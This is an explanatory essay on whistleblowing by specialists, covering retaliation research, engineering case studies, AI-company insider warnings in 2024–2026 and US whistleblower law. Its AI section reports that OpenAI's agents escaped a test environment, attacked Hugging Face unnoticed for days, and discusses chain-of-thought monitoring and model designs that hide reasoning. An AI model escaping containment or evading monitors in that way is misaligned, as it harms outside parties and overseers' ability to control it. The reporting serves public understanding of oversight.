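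Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only well-known cases in which the report succeeded. The sample is also so small that, even for the lists themselves, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But selecting famous cases probably biases the estimate more than chance does, because retaliation makes a better story. If a fifth of all people who report suffer retaliation, and they are five times as likely as the rest to become famous, then 56% of the famous cases will involve retaliation.

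Surveys of ordinary employees avoid this problem. Near and Miceli found retaliation rates from 6% to 38%, according to Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that studies workplace conduct, surveyed more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries for its 2023 survey, according to the compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger. Of those who had reported misconduct, 46% said they had experienced retaliation, according to BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026).

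These surveys have the opposite weakness, because they miss people who no longer have a job. They also depend on employees' judgement, since ECI (2021) measures perceived retaliation. An employee may blame their report for a poor review they would have got anyway, or never learn that they were passed over for promotion because of it.

A specialist who warns of a deadly hazard may face a higher than average risk of reprisal. The social scientist Brian Martin (2025), in *Don't Blow the Whistle!*, cites research finding that reprisals are more likely when the wrongdoer is senior, when the wrongdoing is serious, and when the organisation protects confidentiality poorly. A warning that senior managers have approved something lethal meets the first two conditions. If only one person could have written the warning, confidentiality will not help much.

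### Who speaks up

People are poor judges of whether they would report. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested this on 149 students in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter told each student about a study in Rome in which total isolation had made people panic and hallucinate. Two of them had asked to stop, and the researchers had refused. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to a university research committee.

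When the researchers described this situation to another 138 students, 64.5% predicted they would report the experimenter and 3.6% predicted they would obey. In the real experiment, 9.4% reported him and 76.5% wrote the statement. Nine of the 14 students who reported him had also written the statement. Personality tests did not distinguish the students who reported from those who obeyed.

Fear of dismissal and lack of expertise don't explain this result, because the students could report anonymously and the experimenter had told them plainly what the danger was. Some may have assumed that the committee already reviewing the study would discover the problem without them. An engineer can easily assume the same in an organisation with several layers of safety review.

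There is a similar gap at work, where more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct but fewer than half of those who see it report it, according to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*. Ethisphere sells services to corporate ethics departments, so its data come from companies that chose to take part. Ethisphere gives fear of retaliation as the main reason for silence, but the Amsterdam result suggests that many people would stay silent even without that fear.

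The Psychologist, summarising a 2012 study by Miceli, Near and two co-authors, describes a chilling effect when co-workers do not confirm a person's concern. This is especially bad for a specialist whose colleagues cannot understand the warning, because even sympathetic ones cannot confirm it.

*Whistleblowing in Software Engineering* (Hunt, 2024) analyses a 2019 Ipsos survey of more than 1,000 UK technology workers. Of these workers, 28% had seen decisions about a technology that could harm people or society. Their concerns ranged from addictive products to failures in safety testing. Of those who had seen such decisions, 54% said they had raised the issue with a colleague, 47% with a manager or the personnel department, and 29% with an outside body. Only 10% had done nothing, and 18% had left the company.

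Among those who raised a concern, 78% were satisfied with the outcome. This is much better than famous cases suggest, perhaps partly because many of the concerns were minor and talking to a colleague counted as raising one. The survey also did not record whether anyone removed the danger, so some people may have been satisfied only because somebody listened.

### How a concern moves up and out

In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report outside. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people for information about financial violations. Three quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem internally. Neither figure shows that internal reports usually fail, because an employee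 whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to go to the SEC and is unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

Hunt interviewed seven experienced software engineers and studied three of their cases in detail. One engineer worked for a small company that made hospital ventilators. The engineering manager wanted to run a new model on Windows, although Microsoft's licence ruled out devices in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure or kill someone. The engineer thought Windows was far too complicated to make safe for a ventilator. The manager replied that he had checked with a distributor and its lawyers. A professional body advised the engineer to make the concern widely known inside the company, so the engineer e-mailed all the directors, but this achieved little. By the engineer's account, nobody there understood enough systems engineering to realise what they did not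 know.

Several months later, an office junior told the engineer that a foreign distributor had found new ventilators failing their basic checks. The manager had responded by rewriting the test report to show the machines passing, and backdating it. The engineer took the report to the UK regulator for medical devices, and the company dismissed the engineer within a week. The regulator took about two weeks to acknowledge the complaint. The manager and a test engineer later lost their jobs as well.

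The engineer objected to the company's choice of Windows as an operating system and to a backdated test report. The choice of Windows may have been the greater danger, but understanding why required training in safety-critical software, while anyone could see what was wrong with the report. The engineer argued about Windows only with the company and a professional body, but reported the forgery to the regulator.

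Another of Hunt's engineers was in their first job after university when managers told the team to write code that would detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The team refused, then gave in when managers threatened their jobs. They recorded in the code where the instruction had come from, but told nobody outside the company.

In the remaining case, managers suppressed a critical report on software for a nuclear protection system. An insider told a member of a professional body, who raised the matter at a public inquiry without revealing the source. The company later developed better tools for checking its code. This route particularly suits a specialist with a technical warning, because the professional body had members who could judge the claim and did not work for the company.

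Hunt sees two known patterns in these cases: employees' reluctance to pass on bad news (the "mum effect") and managers' reluctance to hear it (the "deaf effect"). The cases show how escalation can happen but don't measure how often it does. About 370 people attended the events where Hunt sought participants, and 18 got in touch. Each case also relies mainly on one person's memory and lacks the manager's account.

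### Whether reports change anything

Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a study by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that employees exposed 17% of the known frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, more than the SEC, the auditors or the media did. This shows that employees are an important source of discoveries, but not that their reports usually succeed. The study began with frauds that had come to light, so the figure would still be 17% if employees made ten unsuccessful reports for every successful one.

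Martin thinks whistleblowing usually fails. He has spoken to hundreds of whistleblowers through the support group Whistleblowers Australia, and has rarely heard of a clear success. He cites a study by William De Maria in which whistleblowers said that fewer than one in ten of their approaches to official agencies had helped. Martin concludes that legal protection is largely an illusion and that employees should learn to build alliances, gather evidence quietly or leak it anonymously.

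He concedes that people whose employers dealt with a problem promptly have no reason to contact his group, so we cannot infer from his experience how often reporting fails. His advice also fits corruption better than a disputed hazard. An anonymous leak can expose a corrupt manager if the documents are clear enough, but someone has to stay and explain a technical danger. Building support among colleagues helps in both cases.

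The largest study of internal reports, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), is more encouraging. It analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. An increase in hotline use of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements, according to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such systems.

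Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Some executives told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports, which a company can achieve by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

However, the reports may not have caused the difference. Companies with busier hotlines were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company might have both a trusted hotline and fewer lawsuits. Fewer lawsuits also do not necessarily mean less wrongdoing, since a company that hears of a problem early can prepare a better defence.

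AIWI looked at more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that some change at the company followed each time. One of them, Shane Jones, reported that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and Microsoft later updated some of its safety features. Three of the six have since founded organisations. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but cannot find work.

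AIWI chose which cases to publish, so changes in all six cases don't show how often reporting works. It did not ask the companies for their account, and a company may change a product for reasons unrelated to a report. In one case, AIWI credits a former OpenAI employee with influencing legislation but also says that the direct link is unknown.

AIWI is also running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. Respondents could include people who stayed silent, whom studies of whistleblowers leave out, but staff with strong views may be the most likely to respond.

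### Whether protection brings true reports or false ones

Field studies can rarely measure how much wrongdoing goes undiscovered. Mechtenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by running a laboratory experiment in Hamburg, where they knew who had done what. In each round, a player acting as an employer could earn 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed a third party. An employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could report a violation, truthfully or not. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40 points.

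In one version, employees had no protection. In the other, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report, whether or not it was true.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% to 76% | 89% to 97% |
| Employees who reported misbehaviour that had not happened | 14% to 23% | 38% to 81% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
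| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of misbehaviour that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

The higher figure in each range is for less productive employees, whom employers wanted to replace. Protection increased both true and false reports. Prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports, so detection did not improve, and employers did not misbehave less.

The prosecutors' incentives explain part of this. Compared with ignoring a report, investigating it lost a prosecutor 20 points if it was false and gained 10 if it was true. Investigating therefore raised a prosecutor's expected score only if the chance that the report was true exceeded 20/(20 + 10), or two thirds. The share of reports that were true was just above two thirds without protection and below it with protection.

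But false reports cannot fully explain this. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation proved them right. The share of true reports rose to 76%, yet prosecutors still investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when protection exists.

The threshold would be much lower for a deadly hazard. On the figures used earlier, a confidential report that leads only to a test is worth acting on if the chance of a hazard is above 0.1%. A fall in accuracy from 71% to 58% would not change that decision. False reports would mainly use up investigators' time. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people sift them. That is at least 500 tips each, which leaves little time to understand even one difficult technical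 claim.

The false reports in the experiment were also lies rather than false alarms, because each employee knew whether the employer had misbehaved. Requiring proof reduced the lies to between 5% and 19%, with little effect on true reports, because honest employees knew that an investigation would prove them right. A specialist with a 25% chance of being right about a hazard can't be sure of that. A rule that protected only people who turned out to be right would probably deter many specialists from raising concerns worth investigating.

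### From fraud to hazards

Most of this research concerns wrongdoing that outsiders can understand once they see the evidence. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20% of the cases involved safety violations, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Boisjoly could not be as sure about the hazard before the Challenger launch.

The findings on retaliation probably apply fairly well to hazards that colleagues cannot understand, since a manager can resent a warning without understanding it. The expertise gap may even make retaliation easier to justify. Martin observes that employers give other reasons for punishing people who report, and many sincerely believe them. A manager who thinks an engineer's warning is technically wrong can record it as poor judgement, and a court may struggle to tell whether the manager was punishing a mistake or a disclosure.

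The findings on effectiveness are harder to apply to safety hazards. Researchers can count the frauds that employees exposed, because a successful report leads to a fine or a conviction. But a successful warning about a hazard prevents the accident that would have shown the danger was real, and a company that halts a safe product after a false alarm may believe for years that the warning saved lives.

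Stubben and Welch's records come closest to what a study of hazards would need, because they include reports that had no result. The companies' own managers reviewed the reports and recorded the outcomes, which is reasonable for a stolen laptop because managers can check whether it is missing. But if managers could not understand a technical warning, their verdict would be weak evidence of whether it was right.

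A specialist may do better by reporting the part of a problem that an outsider can check, such as a missing test or an altered record, as Hunt's ventilator engineer did. But the easiest part to check may not be the most dangerous. A regulator could make the company correct a forged test report and still leave an unsafe operating system in the ventilator.

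## Warnings from inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people inside AI companies have warned about things an outsider can check, such as the wording of a contract, and about dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. In several cases the company and the employee still disagree about what happened.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them indefinitely from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

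Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April and refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, and he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

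OpenAI backed down within days and released most former employees from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents containing the threat that he had signed, though a chief executive may sign documents without reading every clause.

Members of Congress continued to press OpenAI over the summer. After anonymous whistleblowers complained about the company to the SEC, five senators asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to him about whistleblower protection. In August, CapEdge reported Altman's statement that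 OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity.

Anyone could read the agreement and see what it threatened, so OpenAI had little choice but to change it. Nobody could check Kokotajlo's main worry, which was a forecast of how the company would behave years later. The agreement had made such forecasts harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no worries or had signed away the right to voice them.

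The same month Kokotajlo left, OpenAI fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi finds it credible that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

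### Objections at OpenAI in early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would produce erotica, and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

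The timing is weak evidence for either side. A safety executive's job includes objecting to launches, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. Evidence that OpenAI was more lenient about a similar complaint against an executive who supported the launch would be stronger, but outsiders have no such case to compare.

The next month, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that the world was in peril.

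Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published this account in an investigation that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

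Months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes hundreds of AI agents working together for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face got in touch. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

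An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for them, and needed to move faster. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he replied to California's suit by saying every major AI lab had identified the same problem. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes.

The breach supports the two employees' warning better than the Fremont crash supported Hjortsvang's at BART, because they had said monitoring was missing and OpenAI failed to notice the attack while it was happening. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay of events. Engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what it should catch, so the replay probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked in July. It still suggests that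 the employees had asked for something useful.

### The July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

After the Hugging Face breach, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures including her own. She described the letter as asking the US government to set the pace, and guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. OpenAI employees contributed 394 signatures.

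The letter was an external report about a danger, and its force came from who had signed it rather than from secret evidence. Goldman's argument about counting experts suggests that 1,386 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,386 independent opinions, because the signers read the same research and talk to one another. It is also hard to infer much from the roughly 90% who did not sign, since some presumably disagreed, while others may have feared their employer or never read the letter.

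On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on the social network X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

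Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. The Associated Press reported that he also said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. He objected to the race itself, which researchers continued because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue it.

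Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic was trying its best, he wrote, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.)

The man who resigned and the man who stayed agreed about the hazard. Suppose both put the risk at 10% if Anthropic keeps competing. They have a reason to stay if they think the risk would rise to 11% once Anthropic left the lead to less careful rivals, and a reason to leave if they think a public withdrawal would help bring about regulation and cut the risk to 9%. Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point in a risk like this, and the people at Anthropic who must estimate it also have a financial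 reason to stay.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX also called for a slowdown in September, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Coxon's influence on the calls for a slowdown is hard to judge, since the breach, the July letter and an outside report on the breach had all come first. That public report, by the third-party evaluator METR, was what moved Coxon most. He called it a shock and resigned days after reading it.

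### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October. All three had worked on keeping models' reasoning visible. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps for signs that a model is about to misbehave. During the summer, some AI company staff discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

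*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what led up to the dismissals. Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to pursue such designs. He said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

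OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach and named Korbak as the technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

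On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

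| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring of models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, and use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour; cross-company commitments on monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
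| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme that sets out the case for a model's safety | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

The researchers replied in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, and in posts on X. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt also denied leaking to reporters. Korbak said he got no details of what he had done wrong, and nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

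OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but gave no specific reasons, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself.

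Some evidence favours OpenAI. The investigation began with a real leak and included other employees. Before the firings, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated open criticism. As thezvi notes, an employer may also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

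But those reasons would not have stopped OpenAI from telling the researchers privately, in writing, what they had done. The company also dismissed, on the same afternoon, three of the people who had pressed hardest for outside scrutiny. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right. Korbak said that deleting messages automatically was standard security practice in Silicon Valley. If so, OpenAI presumably has other employees who do it, and how it treated them would be better evidence of its motive than anything either side has yet published.

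Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI rarely enforced, and OpenAI could have enforced it this time because they had become a nuisance. Korbak and his co-authors themselves write that policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time", so an honest mistake about them is quite likely.

### What has happened since the firings

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations. It was easy for the company to agree, since the recommendations mostly repeated things it had already said it supported.

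On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, and complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, about the Hugging Face breach, had left out the two employees' warnings.

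In September Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as describing "deep access" to its internal models and systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three of the fired researchers saw a retreat from Altman's promise, and points out that METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

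The details of Apollo's terms matter to a potential whistleblower. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can independently establish the point or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

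If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes the assessors a poor confidential channel for an employee who fears retaliation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access but also withheld some information, including the designs of its models.

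### Whether colleagues failed to understand

In most of these cases, colleagues inside the company seem to have understood the hazard.

| Case | Fact that others lacked | What people disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | The terms of the exit agreement | Whether OpenAI would behave responsibly in future |
| OpenAI policy executive, January 2026 | No public one | Whether to launch an adult mode |
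| Two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | Possibly the gaps in monitoring | Whether to delay tests and releases |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Whether governments should slow AI development |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | Whether to keep working in the race |
| Korbak and Balesni, autumn 2026 | None that they admit disclosing | How freely staff may talk to outside safety groups |

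Korbak and Balesni say they were doing ordinary safety work with outsiders, and they would not count as whistleblowers under the definition used here. Wang's dismissal is harder to classify because the reason she says OpenAI gave her was unrelated to a warning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly expressed the same worry as the three researchers, that chains of thought were becoming harder to monitor.

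The two employees who wrote about monitoring are the most likely exception. The executives who answered them with a release schedule may have understood the danger and accepted it. Or they may have thought a breakout too unlikely to justify a delay, in which case they had not really understood the hazard. The employees could have tested this by asking the executives what result would justify stopping the tests, then looking for that result in the records of earlier runs.

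Under De George's conditions, these two employees came closest to having a duty to go outside the company. An impartial observer could have understood that nobody was watching a test, even without knowing how the models worked. The employees had already told top executives, and the board would have been the next step. Coxon had no documents that would prove his case, so under De George's conditions he would be allowed to speak but not obliged to.

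Coxon has a greater obligation under Davis's theory, because as a pretraining researcher he helped to create the abilities he fears. Resigning ended his contribution. Whether he also had a duty to speak out depends on whether Anthropic was doing something seriously wrong by competing. Hubinger, who accepted the same facts and stayed, presumably thinks it was not.

The case for withholding information is strongest for model designs. If outsiders learn how to build a more powerful model that reveals less of its reasoning, rivals may copy the design. Korbak and his co-authors say that The Information's article undermined their work on limiting such designs across companies. OpenAI therefore has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to guard this information, although that does not show that the three researchers leaked it. But the risk of copying does not excuse ignoring an internal e-mail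 about monitoring, which would have revealed nothing to a competitor.

If the main duty falls on the organisation, OpenAI should have decided before the investigation began who could tell METR what, and through which channel. Korbak could then have known whether he would lose his job for sending a Signal message, and METR would have known what information it would not receive.

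## How the law judges a belief that others do not share

A specialist who loses a job over a warning can go to a court or tribunal, but the judges will usually know even less about the hazard than the colleagues who rejected the warning. Under most whistleblower laws, judges decide whether the specialist had a reasonable belief in the hazard, rather than whether the hazard was real. The specialist must have sincerely believed the claim, and the belief must have been reasonable given what the specialist knew at the time.

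*Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a decision by the US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board, explains both halves of the test. The board hears appeals under US laws against retaliation in private industry, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or a breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. Parexel tested drugs for their manufacturers. Theresa Neuschafer, a Parexel research nurse, said that in March 2006 she found charts that did not record when volunteers had taken their cognitive tests, and that a colleague then filled in the current time. She and Kathy Sylvester, a department manager, reported this as false data. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal", and by August Parexel had dismissed both women.

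A judge threw out their complaints without a hearing, partly because they had not described a fraud that had already taken place. The board reversed the decision, holding that the act protects employees who are reasonably mistaken or who report a violation that has not happened yet but seems likely. Employees also need not have told the employer why their belief was reasonable. This last rule helps a specialist whose colleagues cannot follow her warning, because she keeps her protection even if she explains it badly.

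### Reasonable to whom?

A belief that is reasonable to someone with twenty years' experience can look like guesswork to others. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, judges compare the employee with a reasonable person who has the same training and experience and faces the same facts. The act covers fraud and securities rules, not physical hazards, but the board cited earlier rulings that apply the same standard under environmental law, and the Department of Labor has applied it to employees who refuse unsafe work.

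A different test applies to federal employees under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most executive branch staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. The test comes from the Federal Circuit's decision in *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, an education specialist at an Air Force base in Nevada, had criticised new standards for colleges that taught on bases, and his supervisor moved him to another post for 120 days. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found that White reasonably believed he had exposed gross mismanagement, because he knew the programme and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him.

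The Federal Circuit, which reviewed the board's decision, held that this was not enough. Judges must ask whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. Congress wrote this test into the act in 2012.

Suppose an engineer monitors the cooling pumps of a nuclear reactor. She sees a faint pattern in one pump's vibration record, and in her experience this pattern appears before a shaft cracks. Her managers see only noise. She reports the pump to the regulator, and her employer fires her.

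If she works for a private power company and the Department of Labor's standard applies, judges will ask whether another vibration specialist could reasonably have read the record as she did. They will probably hear expert witnesses. Her managers' failure to see the pattern should matter little, because they lack her training. But her belief was unreasonable if any competent specialist would have known that a loose sensor produces the same pattern and would have checked for one, even though the law might protect a plant operator who believed the same thing.

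If a whistleblower works at a federal agency's research reactor, judges will ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably share her belief. The Federal Circuit did not specify whether this observer also has her training. If not, much depends on whether she can express her experience as facts. An outsider can draw a conclusion from "this pattern came before six of the last eight cracked shafts", but not from "it looks wrong to me", however good her judgment is. The observer is also assumed to know any facts she could readily have found, such as that a sensor was loose when she could have checked it in ten minutes.

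The two tests may give the same answer more often than their wording suggests, because the Federal Circuit takes expertise into account. In *Lachance* it described an earlier case in which it had counted a Treasury examiner's experience against the examiner's claim. In a later case it counted a police chief's experience in her favour. Both tests are also easier to pass than De George's, which requires convincing an impartial observer. If three out of ten vibration specialists would have read the record as the whistleblower did, a judge could well find her belief reasonable even though most disagreed.

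Agreement from White's colleagues was not enough to make his belief reasonable, since they might have shared his bias or his interest in the outcome. By the same logic, a warning is not unreasonable just because colleagues reject it. In both situations judges have to look at the evidence themselves, which is hard when only specialists can understand it.

### A "substantial and specific" danger

A reasonable belief must be about something the law covers. Federal employees may report a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule, but the danger must be "substantial and specific". The leading case on this phrase concerns Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In November 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter that she had too few officers. The Department of the Interior put her on leave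 three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit named three factors for deciding whether disclosing a danger is protected. The first is how likely the harm is, and disclosing a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should get no protection. The second is how soon the harm may come, with the near future counting for much more than the distant future. The third is how serious the consequences would be.

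Two years later, the Federal Circuit's decision in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) depended on one sentence in the article. Chambers had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the act protected this statement because it identified a place, a cause and a harm that was already happening. The court held that the act did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, although a lack of money had caused the shortage.

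Once an employee shows that a protected statement contributed to her dismissal, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Judges look at how strong the agency's stated reasons are, whether its officials had a motive to retaliate, and how it treats similar employees who have not reported anything. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the department could not meet this burden, and the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered it to cancel Chambers's dismissal six and a half years after she was fired.

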